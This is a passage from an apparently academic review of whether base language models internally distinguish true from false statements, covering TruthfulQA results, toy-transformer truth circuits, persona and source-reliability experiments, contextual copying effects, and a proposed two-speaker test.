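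A model can be calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones. If it gave every plausible text the same probability, its *δ* would be zero, but the classifier would reject everything and be right half the time. The model also has to produce few errors itself, which is unrealistic for obscure facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The capital of France appears far too often for this to be a problem.

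The argument shows that a good predictor's probabilities contain information about validity. To extract it, someone outside the model has to choose the set of plausible answers and compare probabilities with a threshold. The model itself need not compare Berlin with Paris, mark the mismatch in its activations or assign more probability to errors later in the text. The saving from a shared hidden bit, however, gives a reason to carry information about validity forward.

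### When the popular answer is false

Both arguments rely on training text that favors true statements. In the sequences with the hidden bit, the "correct" attribute is in effect the one that most often follows its subject. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data for their proof and discuss real data under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that base models may reproduce the errors they were trained on. A model that predicts what people say will predict a false belief if it is popular enough.

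Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the *TruthfulQA* test around this problem. They define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood under the model's training text, and they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to provoke such answers. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, which are base models, and UnifiedQA, which was trained further to answer questions. With a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, the largest GPT-3 did best, avoiding falsehoods on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

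Larger models generally did worse. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered that it will shatter into a million pieces, while the version with 175 billion parameters predicted seven years of bad luck. This would be expected if larger models learn the training text better, including its superstitions.

Other explanations were possible. Lin and colleagues had selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so that model might have failed some of the remaining ones because of its own quirks. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little. To test for quirks of phrasing, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed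 the scores. Imitation was therefore probably a large part of the problem, at least for the models of 2021.

The trend has not lasted. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom helped create the benchmark, wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seemed to improve with scale even for base models, although they were unsure whether this held when models write their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models and found that truthfulness tended to fall as reasoning improved in models below about 3.5 billion parameters, and to rise with it in larger ones. The largest GPT-3 model was far above that size and still did badly, but many of the questions had been chosen because that model got them wrong. Training data also mattered. A Phi model with one billion parameters,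 trained on curated text, showed the same relationship between reasoning and truthfulness as models ten times its size trained on web text.

Some of the scores may not measure truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models performed similarly on both versions, which suggests that the models had not relied much on these patterns in the answers. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier can still pick the true answer in the new version 68.9% of the time without the question, using six surface features such as length and hedging. A quarter of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A cleaned set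 of 476 pairs removes nearly all of the classifier's advantage over guessing and largely preserves the ranking of models.

Even a fair score would not settle whether a base model registers the claim about Berlin as false, because the test measures only answers. A model that continues a quiz with "seven years of bad luck" might be predicting a superstitious speaker while registering that the claim is false. The model also has to predict well-informed writers, so it might need the correct answer to predict a page that debunks the superstition.

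Levinstein and Herrmann treat truth-tracking as an empirical question partly because true beliefs don't help in some models from evolutionary theory. In some of these models, organisms do better if they misperceive the payoffs of an interaction. In others, learning from the environment isn't worthwhile. The benefit of true beliefs probably varies across text too. Knowing the facts helps a predictor a lot with a quiz followed by its answer key, and very little with a forum where everyone repeats the same myth.

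The kind of error in the training data matters, as well as how often errors occur. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a 418-million-parameter model trained from scratch preferred the correct answer in 87% of pairs when the errors in its data were random, but in only 49% when the errors followed a coherent rule. Popular myths are often more coherent than random mistakes.

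More pretraining doesn't reliably lead a model to favour truth over what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in pretraining. The prompts contained examples that were obviously true or false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, so a model that judged by what sounds true would do badly. The models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by what sounds true, rather than improving steadily. Log loss generally keeps falling during pretraining, so in these runs better prediction didn't consistently bring better judgement of what was true.

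## Training experiments: when models learn to separate true from false

False statements in web text differ from true ones in style, topic and frequency, so it is hard to tell what a model trained on that text has learned. Researchers can remove these differences by writing their own text and training a small model on it from scratch. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with their four-token sequences, in which a hidden bit determines whether two subject–attribute pairs are both correct or both random.

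### A truth check in one layer

Their simplest model has one layer. Its single attention head averages over the tokens read so far, and a normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length. Each token has its own coordinates, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Write *e* for coordinates that record what the model has read and *u* for coordinates that hold the scores of possible next tokens. Before averaging, attention multiplies each token by a learned matrix *W*. After training, *W* acted on subjects and attributes as follows:

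$$W e_{\text{France}} = \beta_1 u_{\text{Paris}} - \alpha_1 e_{\text{France}}, \qquad W e_{\text{Berlin}} = \alpha_2 e_{\text{Germany}} - \beta_2 u_{\text{Berlin}}$$

All four coefficients are positive. "France" therefore adds a vote for Paris and subtracts France, while "Berlin" adds Germany and subtracts a vote for Berlin. "Paris" works like "Berlin", adding France and subtracting a vote for Paris. With every coefficient set to 1, the two possible pairs sum to

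$$\text{France, Paris:}\quad 0 \qquad\qquad \text{France, Berlin:}\quad u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Berlin}} + e_{\text{Germany}} - e_{\text{France}}$$

What the model recalls cancels what the text states in the true pair, but four terms are left over in the false pair. The check runs in both directions, comparing Paris with Berlin and Germany with France.

The leftover terms make the vector longer. At the second token, the model adds half of the sum (because it averages over two tokens) to a vector that has a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position. The resulting vector has length √2 (about 1.41) after "Paris" and √3 (about 1.73) after "Berlin". Normalisation divides every coordinate by that length, so the position coordinate falls from 1 to 0.71 after "Paris" and to 0.58 after "Berlin". A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

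Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. The vector for each pair would be the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the vectors for France–Paris and Germany–Berlin would add up to the same total as those for France–Berlin and Germany–Paris. A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs would then have the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, so it couldn't score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

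If the text continues with "Spain", the right answer is Madrid. With the coefficients at 1 and the positional terms left out, Madrid scores 0.27 after France–Paris, and every other city scores zero. After France–Berlin, Madrid and Paris both score 0.24, because nothing has cancelled the contribution to Paris's score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that after a false pair, the right answer always ties with an uncancelled answer like this. The extra length matters more when the coefficients are larger. If they are all 3, Madrid scores 0.71 after the true pair but 0.41 after the false one.

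So the model becomes less confident after a false statement, but the adjustment is rather crude. The best prediction after a random first attribute would give all attributes equal probability, whereas this model still favours Madrid and Paris.

### Facts first, truth later

The one-layer analysis fixes the attention pattern and the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models in which all parameters could change, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and *ρ* = 0.99, so that 99% of the sequences were true.

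The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that stage it gave the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1 even in false sequences. It had stored the link between France and Paris, but processing "Berlin" did not change its next prediction. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, and then the change was abrupt. By then the model had trained on nearly a million sequences, roughly 10,000 of them false. The probability of the correct attribute in false sequences fell at about the same time. The long delay is consistent with the truth bit reducing log loss only slightly when almost all text is true.

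The trained model learned a similar circuit. Along the main axis of variation in the embeddings, each subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its attribute's, so the two embeddings in a true pair nearly cancelled when averaged. Probes did better than always guessing the majority class only after normalisation.

In these one-layer models, the separation was much clearer at the second subject than at the first attribute. The model can put off checking whether "Berlin" was wrong until "Spain", where it first uses the result. A probe that reads activations only at "Berlin" could therefore miss the check. In four of five runs with three layers, however, the model made the check at the first attribute and copied the result forward.

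Raising *ρ* to 0.999 delayed the separation but didn't prevent it. At *ρ* = 1, where every training sequence is true, the separation never appeared in the fully trained models. It did appear in the simplified model, because that model's fixed attention always mixes the first pair into the next prediction, and this produces the cancelling pattern even without false sequences. If training can also adjust attention, the model quickly learns to ignore the first pair, which only adds noise when all the text is true. A calculation by Ravfogel and colleagues supports this explanation for *ρ* = 1, though they say it doesn't explain why the separation survives with trainable attention when *ρ* is lower. Even so, a model trained on an encyclopedia with no errors might be worse at registering false statements than one trained on text with a few errors.

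### From tokens to sentences

Results were similar with real sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues took statements from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual assertions, and made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind. They paired true statements with true ones and false with false, and again 99% of the pairs were true. They then trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on these pairs. The models first memorised the facts, then learned to separate true from false almost perfectly in the last layer, and finally became less confident after false statements. Their confidence fell faster in some runs than in others.

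Each of these models saw only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on several relations would use the same signal for a wrong employer and a wrong capital. Ravfogel and colleagues leave transfer between relations to future work. This is the most important gap in the evidence on whether a base model has a concept of truth or a list of facts. One way to fill it would be to train a model on many relations that share one truth bit, but never pair capitals with employers. If a wrong capital then made the model less certain about employers, the signal would have transferred between relations.

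They also looked for the two phases in a real base model, Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. Each prompt placed a statement after others that were either all true or all false, and they used a probe to classify which kind of context it was. The third column below shows how much a false context increased entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's prediction is.

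| Training step | Correct token ranked first | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranked every true context above every false one, and 0.5 is chance. As in the toy models, Pythia's uncertainty after false context kept growing after memorisation had nearly levelled off. But there was no abrupt second phase, and the probe was already improving while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because real training keeps introducing new ones. The mechanism also seems to differ. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer circuit proves that next-token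 prediction can produce a truth signal without labels or stylistic cues, but it probably doesn't describe how large base models do it.

### Speakers who share a persona

In the persona explanation, the model can also use similarities between speakers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give the BBC and the *New York Times* as examples of speakers with similar beliefs and styles. Once a model has placed a speaker in a cluster of truthful speakers, it can predict true statements from that speaker on subjects where it has never seen the speaker before. They add that this works only if truthful speakers in the training text have features in common.

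The researchers first tested Alpaca, a chat model. They gave it questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, recorded its activations before it began to answer, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65% at layer 17. Probes on the fixed instruction before the question did no better than random guessing. Scores rose as the model read more of the question, and rose only slightly further once it had read the finished answer.

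Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model infers a persona from the question, but it could equally be a sign that some questions are harder. A question that presupposes a superstition is likely to get a superstitious answer, and the activations may reflect that presupposition without representing any speaker. The probe beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone, but Joshi and colleagues say it probably detects style or false presuppositions.

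They also fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which shared no facts with the training questions. They trained the control models on the same number of ordinary trivia or search questions.

| Fine-tuning of Alpaca | Truthful on TruthfulQA (people judging) | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
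| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Search questions (MS MARCO) | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Since no facts carried over, something more general must have changed. On TruthfulQA, part of the change could be a habit of answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct there. The separate set controls for this, and there the gain from training on true answers was only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. The fall after training on false answers was much larger. So there is better evidence that Alpaca can become generally untruthful than that it can become generally truthful, though neither result shows what a base model would do.

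### Reliable in one area, reliable in others

To test the second half of their hypothesis, Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on arithmetic. They gave each operator two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and randomly chose one to count as true. Each equation began with a token naming its speaker. For every operator, reliable speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and unreliable speakers used it at most 20%.

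In the main experiment, the training data showed speakers A, B and C using all four operators and speakers D to G using only three. The experiment then tested which meaning the model would predict when one of D to G used the fourth. When A and B were reliable on all four operators and C was unreliable on all four, the model predicted that G, who had been reliable on three, would also be reliable on the fourth, and that D, who had been unreliable on three, would be wrong.

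Joshi and colleagues then removed the persona by making A, B and C each reliable on a different pair of operators. The training data still included the true meaning of every operator, but the model now predicted false answers from G on the fourth operator, because the most similar speaker in the training data happened to be wrong on it. The model's predictions had no clear pattern. In a related test, probes tested on new operators were better at predicting truthful answers when the training data contained a truthful persona.

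By the same logic, the pupil's answer of "Berlin" should lead a model to predict arithmetic mistakes only if its training text contains enough speakers who are unreliable across subjects.

A further test used separate probes to read the true and false answers from the activations just before the model's answer. Control probes read the answer to an unrelated operation. Depending on the speaker, the probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases (45% to 48% for the control) and the false answer in 79% to 96% (about 25% for the control). The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one according to the speaker. If large base models work like this, the correct answer is available even while they predict a mistake, as the marked test paper would require.

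The arithmetic probing experiment has a weakness as evidence about truth, because two speakers favour one meaning and two the other, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the same kind of data. The model learned which speakers go together, as in Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, and had no reason to treat one group as right. It could also identify the group from the speaker token, whereas in real text it would have to rely on style. Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences have no such cue, so the only evidence about reliability is whether the first statement matches the facts. Both processes could occur in the same model. A base model processing a conspiracy website might identify the persona from its capital letters before checking any claim, but it would need to check claims against the facts to predict less accurate text on a polite, well-spelled page that gives Berlin as the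 capital of France.

A model that can identify a speaker may not reliably apply what it knows about that speaker. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested checkpoints of the base model OLMo3-32B by showing them about a hundred questions and answers on the life of an unnamed historical figure, such as Hitler. From two trillion training tokens onward, the model could name Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required using the identity, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging checkpoints reduced such swings in a related test but didn't remove them.

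### Which sources a model learns from

The speaker's reliability affects what a model predicts within one document, and it might also affect what the model learns from a document. If a website has often been wrong, a good learner should be slower to store that site's next claim about France.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a base model, in two stages. They gave famous people random aliases. Some documents defined an alias, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and others asked and answered questions about it, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did.

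In the second stage, the model read new definitions without questions, some with each tag. When it was then tested on the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the model simply had to give the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, as measured by log loss, but it made less use of the definitions with the other tag when answering questions.

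When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags correct 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the good tag than on right definitions with the bad one. The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters, and it also appeared in GPT-Neo, LLaMA2-7B and T5-3B.

One result doesn't fit. When asked for names after two-stage training, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

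Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it unlikely that the model stores each definition with a note of its source and checks the note when it answers. Probes on the activations during a question couldn't tell which tag the alias had come with, at least for the word order used in the main experiment. They found some evidence that, after the first stage, a reliable-looking definition changes the parameters in a direction closer to the one that would improve answers about the alias than an unreliable-looking definition does. If so, the source's reputation affects learning but isn't stored in a form that anyone could read. A base model might partly learn a claim from a bad website without keeping any record that the website was bad.

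In a footnote to this work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues report the closest test of what a model learns from text that labels a claim false. They skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with "is". When asked about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, it did no better with "is" than with "is not". A statement that xyz is not Cleopatra may therefore have linked xyz to facts about Cleopatra's life about as strongly as a statement that xyz is Cleopatra. This was one small fine-tuning experiment on a 2023 model, and web pages that debunk a claim usually say much more than "is not". But it suggests that a document titled "No, Berlin is not the capital of France" might strengthen the model's association between Berlin and the capital of France.

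Source tags can also affect how much a model remembers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies listing facts such as birthdays and employers. When the useful biographies made up only an eighth of the training tokens, and the rest was "junk", the models stored 20 times less about the useful people than models that had seen them equally often (100 times) without junk. Even when the models saw each useful fact 300 times, a threefold loss remained. The researchers then added a special token to the start of every useful biography, much like writing "wikipedia.org" above it, without telling the models what it meant. This cut the loss to a factor of two at 100 exposures and removed it at 300.

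The junk wasn't false, however. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared in training once or never. When the junk instead described the same thousand people repeatedly, it did no harm. The token therefore marked text whose details would be repeated, and popular myths are repeated too. If a model learns to store more from a website because other websites repeat its claims, it will learn a widely shared error from that website as readily as a fact.

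### Errors that agree with one another

In most of these experiments, the true statements are consistent with each other and the false ones are random, so it is hard to tell whether a model prefers truth or consistency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) separates the two by training models from scratch on text in which each mathematical problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors are random for some models and follow one false rule for others.

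The usual way to score such models compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, which overstates how well they separate true from false. Suppose half of all documents give Paris as the capital of France and the other half name one of ten wrong cities at random. A model that only copies these frequencies gives Paris 50% and Berlin 5%, so it scores well. The 2026 experiments used a fairer method that compares the correct answer with the combined probability of every wrong answer the error generator could have produced, which gives the same model a score of 50%.

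| Model size | Errors in the training text | Correct answer beats one wrong answer | Correct answer's share against all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | Random | 87.4% | 59.0% |
| 418 million | Random | 87.3% | 56.3% |
| 418 million | One false rule | 49.4% | 49.7% |

Models therefore prefer correct answers to random errors, but only modestly, and the original 87% greatly overstated this preference. They generally showed no preference for correct answers over those produced by a single false rule. The exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 55.6% of pairs, for reasons that remain unclear. When the false rule was more common than the truth in the training data, models preferred the false answer. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the rule,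 and in 90% when 80% did.

An earlier version of the work attributed the preference to compression, on the view that random errors take more memory to store than a rule. The current version no longer presents this as a finding, because the supporting results disappeared under the fairer score. The score instead depended on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, the correct answers' share was about 55% to 57% when the error was chosen at random, and 43% to 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined it. The drop may partly reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic, since the correct answer still ranked above the particular error that the digit selected.

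Consistent errors in Wikipedia text gave a similar result. Models of up to 86 million parameters were trained on a mixture of real paragraphs and paragraphs with every name swapped according to one fixed scheme, such as Japan replacing France and Tokyo replacing Paris. They preferred the real version in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Some swapped sentences were still true, though. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan."

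These results limit what the one-layer circuit can explain, since the false attributes in its training data were random. If the false sequences instead followed a second complete map of Europe, with Berlin always in France and Paris always in Germany, the model would have two consistent sets of facts to memorise. It could still learn a signal for which map a speaker was using, which would improve its predictions. But only the relative frequency of the two maps would distinguish the true one from the false one. In real text, scattered mistakes about capitals are more like the random errors, while a conspiracy theory or a long series of novels is more like the second map.

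## What pretrained models predict after a speaker says something false

Researchers can test the Berlin example directly on a full-sized base model by putting false statements into a text, beginning another statement, and measuring the probability the model gives to the correct ending. If the claim about France makes the model predict more errors, as the calculation with careful and careless speakers implies, that probability should fall.

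Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with the base model Llama 3 8B, placing CounterFact statements about which language a person speaks after either true or false statements of the same kind. Across 128 sets of sentences, the log loss on the correct language was 1.52 higher after two false sentences than after two true ones. This means the correct language was about 4.6 times less probable after the false sentences ($e^{1.52} \approx 4.6$).

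A model that gave the correct language a probability of 0.9 after true sentences would give it only about 0.2 after false ones. That drop is bigger than in the example of the careful and careless speakers, where hearing two errors instead of two true statements lowers the chance that the next statement is true from 0.98 to 0.50. Either Llama 3 8B expects someone who has made two such errors to be wrong nearly every time, or something besides a judgement of the speaker's reliability contributes to the drop. Because the 1.52 is a difference between two contexts, part of it may also come from the true sentences raising the probability of the correct language.

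The same experiment included a steering test. A linear classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy at all the middle and late layers. At layer 11, where preliminary tests had found the best separation, the researchers averaged the activations for true statements ($\mu_T$) and for false ones ($\mu_F$), then changed every token's activations $h$ to

$$h' = h + 3(\mu_T - \mu_F).$$

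Steering the base model along the direction that separates true from false tended to make the correct language more likely, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the model uses this direction to make predictions and doesn't only represent it. But a vector that favours correct answers in any context would have the same effect, so steering may not have cancelled a judgement about the speaker. The prompts also covered only languages, so it is unclear whether the same vector would help with capitals.

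### Worked examples with wrong answers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined the internals of models as the models followed false examples. They tested eight base models, including GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 2 7B, and chat versions of three of them. Each prompt gave up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, followed by a new item. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently swapped in others, so that every positive review was labelled "negative".

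Across 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 28 percentage points lower after 40 examples with swapped labels than after 40 with correct labels. The researchers used the logit lens to find where the difference arose. This technique applies the model's final step to the activations at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy rose similarly whether the labels were correct or swapped. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, and accuracy after swapped labels then declined.

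| Parts of GPT-J switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy after swapped labels | Accuracy after correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward parts | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Attention in the late layers therefore causes most of the loss in accuracy. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. In a toy task where the prompt had labelled tomato, garlic and kale "sport", such a head attends to "sport" when the model reaches "beet", and makes that word more likely. Switching off the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly on the toy task closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels on the 14 real datasets, while switching off five random heads barely reduced it.

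The effect was clearest in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX 20B, a larger base model, removing the late layers raised accuracy after swapped labels by less than a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

In GPT-J, at least, the correct answer seems to remain available, as it must for a model to predict a pupil's marked test paper. But an attention head can copy the wrong label "sport" from one vegetable to another without representing anything about the person who labelled them.

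### Copying

Later models share BERT's tendency to repeat words from the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found this tendency, which they call contextual entrainment, in GPT-2 XL, three base Llama models and one chat version. When a random word such as "Promotion" came before an unrelated question, the models became more likely to give it as the answer. In some cases, such a word became 10 to 100 times more likely.

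One of their prompts for the base model Llama 3.1 8B resembles the Berlin example. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of Nigeria. The correct answer, Abuja, still ranked first, but Berlin came second and Moscow fourth. When the researchers switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Berlin wasn't in the prompt, so the model had apparently recalled Germany's real capital while processing the false statement. This is evidence that the model stores the correct fact, but the mention of Germany alone might have been enough to raise Berlin's rank.

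Copying alone could still explain the result for Llama 3 8B, even though the true sentences there also contained names of languages, because Niu and colleagues found that false sentences increase copying more than true ones do. They didn't establish why. The model might respond to the falsehood itself, or only to the word being unexpected.

Even true sentences can make a model's answers much less accurate. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked models questions such as which country Tokyo is in, after either a true sentence about something else ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about the same thing ("Tokyo is part of France").

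| Model | Correct with no added sentence | After a true sentence about another subject | After a false sentence about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

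The base version of Gemma was less accurate after the true sentence than after the false one. A drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a base model has judged the speaker, unless an equally distracting true sentence causes a smaller drop. The sentences affected the chat models much less, so results from chat models are a poor guide to base models.

One way to separate copying from a judgement about the speaker is to check which wrong answers gain probability. Copying should favour wrong words already in the text. If the model is instead predicting an unreliable speaker, any common mistake could gain probability. A second test is to follow the false statement with a question that needs a different kind of answer. "Berlin" is not a plausible answer to 7 × 8, so if 56 still loses probability to other numbers after "The capital of France is Berlin", copying is unlikely to be the reason.

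### A text full of wrong answers

The model may be predicting text that is meant to contain errors. Two false sentences in a row about people's native languages could well come from an exercise in spotting mistakes, where the correct language should be very unlikely. This would explain a 4.5-fold drop better than ordinary carelessness by the writer does.

Some of Halawi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that matched the swap, about twice as often after 40 examples as with none. But random labels, which follow no rule, still lowered its accuracy by 15 points, about half as much as swapped labels did. The model also seems to do more than learn new names for the categories. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film reviews, predictions from the intermediate layers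 were no longer better than chance, so the ordinary meaning of the labels had mattered.

If the model has inferred that the text is an exercise in spotting mistakes, it should predict errors from any speaker, so a change of speaker shouldn't raise the probability it gives to true statements. That probability should rise if the model has instead inferred that the first speaker is unreliable.

### Losing confidence

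False sentences might also just make the model less confident in all its predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues found that confidence fell after false statements in both their one-layer transformer and the base model Pythia-6.9B. But this explanation partly overlaps with the idea that the model judges the speaker to be unreliable, since that judgement would also make its predictions less certain.

General uncertainty and a judgement about the speaker differ in what triggers them and in which words they make more likely. Any strange text should cause general uncertainty, including a scrambled sentence or a surprising truth, such as that France's longest land border is with Brazil. General uncertainty should also spread probability over all sorts of words, while a judgement about a pupil who wrote that the capital of France is Berlin should favour the errors pupils make. GPT-J's growing preference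 for one particular wrong label is hard to explain by general uncertainty alone.

Misleading text doesn't always make models unsure, either. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models, including the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, passages rewritten to contain plausible errors. The models then gave wrong answers, with little sign of uncertainty, to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. But these passages addressed the question itself, so the models could adopt the false answer, whereas a false statement about France doesn't answer a question about Spain.

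The same problem of interpretation arises with computer code, which contains many natural mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a language model trained further on code but not as a chat assistant. Codex wrote buggier programs when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. Its developers doubted that the bugs had merely confused it, because such bugs are common in its training data. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger versions wrote better code overall, but the gap between clean and buggy prompts grew. A model that predicts text better might well become more sensitive to signs of a careless programmer.

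A program can also fail without any such judgement by the model. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave code-completion models half-finished programs. On one benchmark, 41% to 55% of their completions worked when the first half was clean, but only 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug. Often the models wrote the same completion as they had for the clean version, which no longer worked because of the bug. A researcher who measured only the success rate could easily mistake this failure to react to the bug for lower expectations of the programmer.

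### Two speakers, one of them wrong about France

A better test puts two named speakers in one text:

> Nora says that the capital of France is Berlin. Sam says that the capital of Italy is Rome.

The text then continues with either "Nora says that the chemical symbol for gold is" or "Sam says that the chemical symbol for gold is". Everything before the last sentence is identical, so the model has read the same words and the same falsehood in both versions. The quantity of interest is the difference that the name makes:

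$$D = \ln p(\text{Au} \mid \text{Sam}) - \ln p(\text{Au} \mid \text{Nora})$$

If the model judged Sam and Nora separately, as in the example with careful and careless speakers, Sam's next statement would be true with probability 0.96 and Nora's with 0.57, so *D* would be about 0.5. Under the other explanations, *D* would be close to zero.

| What the false sentence does | Nora's answer about gold | Sam's answer about gold |
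|---|---|---|
| Makes its own words more likely | "Berlin" slightly more likely | The same |
| Suggests a list of wrong answers | "Au" much less likely | The same |
| Lowers confidence in general | "Au" less likely | The same |
| Suggests that Nora is unreliable | "Au" less likely | Hardly any change |

Researchers would have to swap the names and the order of the sentences across many texts to rule out effects of a particular name or of who spoke last. They would also need versions in which Nora says something true but surprising, such as the fact about Brazil. If that lowers her expected accuracy as much as the Berlin claim does, the model is responding to improbable statements rather than false ones. Having Nora speak about several other subjects afterward would show how far the effect extends. If the model predicts that she will be wrong about Spain but right about gold, it has lowered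 her expected accuracy only for geography.

No published study appears to have run this test on a base model. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) ran a related test on DialoGPT, a model trained to continue online conversations rather than to act as an assistant. DialoGPT tended to assign a contradiction lower probability when it came from the same speaker than when the speaker had changed. A model must keep track of who said what to judge Nora and Sam separately, but this result doesn't show that it tracks which speaker is accurate, because a speaker can be consistent and always wrong.

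The closest experiment is on chat models. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level each week. Every prompt included a log in which one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Six chat models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated new claims from 0 to 100.

All six models gave new river forecasts 15 to 41 points more credence when they came from the better forecaster. Five also gave 18 to 30 points more credence to that person's claims about the natural causes of local events, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, while the increase for Llama was only 3 points. When the claim named a spirit as the cause, the better forecasting record added at most 6 points in any model. This could be partly because the models gave such claims almost no credence to begin with,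 but in four of the six, the difference between natural and spiritual claims remained in a version of the village where spirits exist. These models seem to treat a speaker as reliable on some subjects and not others.

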